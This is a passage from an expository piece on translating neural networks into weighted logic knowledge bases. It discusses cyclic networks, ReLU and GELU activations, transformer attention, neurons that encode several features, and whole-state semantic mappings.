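| 100 | 6.3 × 10²⁹ | 101 |

So parity is difficult only for some rule formats. The short version assumes that the inputs are exactly 0 or 1 and that the neurons switch sharply between their two states. At τ = 0.3, Wilhelm and colleagues' extraction allows an active input to be as low as 0.7, so 100 active inputs guarantee a total of only 70. H₇₁ has to be inactive at that total, because 70 inputs at 1 also produce it. H₇₁ therefore has no activator, and neither do the 29 hidden neurons after it. A trained network might also compute parity differently, with hidden neurons that have no simple meaning.

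### Cycles

Wilhelm and colleagues consider only networks without cycles. Giordano and Theseider Dupré allow cycles but assume that the network settles into a stable state.

*A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) gives a simple example of a network that may never settle. Three neurons with step activations form a loop, and each one copies the state of the one before it. If the network starts at (1, 0, 0), it moves to (0, 1, 0), then to (0, 0, 1), then back to (1, 0, 0), and repeats this cycle forever.

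A weighted knowledge base for this loop does not capture that behaviour. In a φ-coherent model, each individual must be a stable state, and the only stable states are (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The knowledge base therefore entails that X₁ ⊑ X₂ holds to degree 1. This is correct for the stable states, but it fails in the network that started at (1, 0, 0), where X₁ is active without X₂ at every third step.

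This impossibility applies to a logic without time, but the temporal version by Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré removes it in principle. With a "next" operator, we could write "if X₁ is active now, X₂ is active next", which is true at every step.

A logic with time can even make a cycle an advantage. Suppose a recurrent network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and has to determine whether the number of ones is odd. It only has to remember one thing, whether the number has been odd so far:

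| Odd so far? | Next symbol | Odd afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | no |
| no | 1 | yes |
| yes | 0 | yes |
| yes | 1 | no |

These four rules describe the network for sequences of any length, while a list of rules that don't refer to time would double in size with each additional symbol.

### Activation functions

Wilhelm and colleagues use the logistic function but explain how to adapt their test to any S-shaped function with values between fixed limits a and b. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, has values between −1 and 1, so we can write each output y as 2y′ − 1, where y′ is between 0 and 1. The weighted sum becomes (β − Σw) + 2Σwy′, so the weights double and the bias changes by a constant. A neuron counts as active if its output is 1 − τ or more and inactive if it is −1 + τ or less, and τ has to be below 1 instead of below 0.5.

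Many modern networks instead use ReLU, which returns 0 for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its output has no upper limit, so the worst-case test for activators fails. A parent with a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10 from the weighted sum if its output is 1,000. An activator would therefore have to list every parent with a negative weight as inactive.

If the inputs are between 0 and 1 and the network has no cycles, each ReLU neuron has a maximum output, so we can rescale all hidden outputs to between 0 and 1 without changing what the network computes. Dividing a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number divides its output by the same number, and multiplying its outgoing weights by that number cancels the change. The φ-coherent translation then works exactly with an activation function that caps values at 1, because no hidden neuron exceeds 1.

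A deeper problem for the propositional translation is that the extracted rules depend on a choice of scale that doesn't affect the network's behaviour. Suppose a ReLU neuron outputs 0.8 for some input. If we halve its incoming weights and bias and double its outgoing weights, the network gives the same results, but the neuron now outputs 0.4. At τ = 0.3, this changes it from active to ambiguous.

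GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, also decreases over part of its range. Raising the weighted sum from −3 to −0.75 lowers the output from about −0.004 to about −0.170. This violates even faithfulness, the weakest of the three conditions on weighted knowledge bases. The φ-coherent translation still works because it does not need an increasing function.

| Function, after any rescaling | Faithful | Coherent | φ-coherent |
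|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, hyperbolic tangent | yes | yes | yes |
| ReLU | yes | not always | yes |
| GELU | not always | not always | yes |

A translation can also use ranges of outputs instead of the states "active" and "inactive". Sebastian Thrun's validity interval analysis does this, extracting if–then rules by propagating ranges through the network. Ranges work for outputs of any scale, but a rule such as "if N₁ is between 0.31 and 0.58, then N₂ is above 1.7" is harder to read than one about active neurons.

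### Attention

All the translations so far assume that each connection has one fixed weight. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also use attention, which recalculates some weights for each input. At each position in a text, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at one position by the keys at the others to get scores. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result is the weighted sum of the values.

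In practice, queries, keys and values are long vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the problem. Suppose word A has a key of 1 and word B a key of 0:

| Query | Scores for A and B | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 and 0 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| −2 | −2 and 0 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The inclusion T(Result) ⊑ A would need a weight of 0.881 in one case and 0.119 in the other, although the trained parameters are the same.

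Attention multiplies activations by each other, and no choice of weights or activation function lets a neuron do this from a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a neuron with parents x and y must output their product, xy. If its output is φ(β + w₁x + w₂y), any two inputs with the same weighted sum give the same output. But we can always change x and y so that the weighted sum stays the same while their product changes.

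Allowing conjunctions as properties would help. In product logic, another standard fuzzy logic, the degree of "X and Y" is the product xy of their degrees, so an inclusion such as T(C) ⊑ X ⊓ Y would add a multiple of xy to the score for C. This could represent the multiplication step in attention, at least for activations between 0 and 1, but not the softmax step, which divides by a sum over all positions.

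A logic that describes the whole text at once may avoid the problem. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) list transformers as equivalent to first-order logic with majority statements, such as "more than half of the positions in the text contain a noun". They use "equivalent" to mean that each network in a class corresponds exactly to a knowledge base and vice versa. The same list gives graph networks with readouts as equivalent to FOC₂, but these networks can also compute properties that FOC₂ cannot express, so transformers may not be strictly equivalent to their listed logic either. d'Avila Garcez and Odense add that even a proven equivalence does not necessarily show how to translate a particular network.

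They also describe a case in which softmax makes a logical description easier. If a classifier applies softmax to its outputs and selects the highest, exactly one class is true for every input, regardless of the weights, so we can write this rule down without examining the trained network. But the rule depends on selecting the highest output rather than applying a threshold. If three classes have shares of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, none of them is active at τ = 0.3.

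### Neurons that respond to several things

A translation that uses one proposition or concept per neuron is easiest to read if each neuron stands for one thing. The neuron that Sen Sarma and colleagues labelled "fence" in 2026 shows how badly this can fail, since most images without a fence also activated it. A network can also spread a feature over several neurons and use each neuron for several features. For example, four neurons can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair:

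| Feature | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| dog | N₁, N₂ |
| car | N₁, N₃ |
| snow | N₁, N₄ |
| tree | N₂, N₃ |
| bridge | N₂, N₄ |
| boat | N₃, N₄ |

N₁ responds to dogs, cars and snow, so "N₁ is active" has no simple meaning. A rule about N₁ can still be sound even though people cannot read it. If each image shows only one feature, we can restore the meaning by representing "dog" as N₁ ∧ N₂. With 100 neurons, pairs could represent 4,950 features this way.

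An image that shows both a dog and a boat activates all four neurons, as does one with a car and a bridge or one with snow and a tree. If each neuron is either on or off, no rule about the neurons can determine which objects the image shows, because all three pairs produce the same state. This way of storing features therefore works only if few of them occur at the same time.

Researchers try to recover such features from a trained network with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reproduce one layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Its features could replace neurons as the basic propositions of a translation. But because the reproduction is approximate, a rule sound for the features may be wrong for the original network. Someone also has to find out what each feature means.

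### Mapping whole states

Odense and d'Avila Garcez offer a more general way to handle neurons without a clear meaning. They interpret a state of the whole network as information about which interpretations are possible, so single neurons do not have to correspond to propositions. In the example with six features, the state in which only N₁ and N₂ are active would correspond to "there is a dog and nothing else". The state with all four neurons active would correspond to a set of interpretations, including one with a dog and a boat and another with a car and a bridge.

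They divide the neurons into visible ones, which carry logical information, and hidden ones, which only help with the computation. Two states that differ only in hidden neurons count as the same. Their first example uses three statements: A is true, C is true if A is, and C is true if B is. The network has a step neuron for each of A, B and C, and a hidden neuron h between the first two and C. All neurons update at the same time:

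| Step | A | B | h | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The network settles with A and C true and B false, which is what follows from the three statements if everything that does not follow counts as false. More generally, the framework combines the information from all states the network converges to, and the result has to be the set of models of the knowledge base. The framework also covers networks that update at random. These networks do not have to stop in one state, because the models can correspond to the states with a probability above 0.

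A translation that uses sets of interpretations is sound only if the set of possibilities for an input leads to the correct set of possibilities for the output, and each translation needs its own proof of this. Wilhelm and colleagues' base treats an ambiguous input as two possibilities, active and inactive, but its conclusion in the counterexample is still wrong.

The framework also leaves many choices open, including how many updates count as a single step. In the loop of three neurons, only two of the eight states are stable if a step is one update, but all eight are stable if a step is three updates, because each state then returns to itself. The same weights therefore encode two different knowledge bases, depending on the step size.

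The framework would be trivial if we could choose any mapping we liked. We could take any network that settles into a stable state and declare that this state means "penguins fly". D'Avila Garcez and Odense acknowledge that, without a principled mapping, every network represents every possible piece of knowledge, and they compare the difficulty to similar problems in the philosophy of mind. They require the mapping to fit the network's training data and the encoded knowledge to be useful for learning from those data, but they say that no general conditions yet guarantee either.
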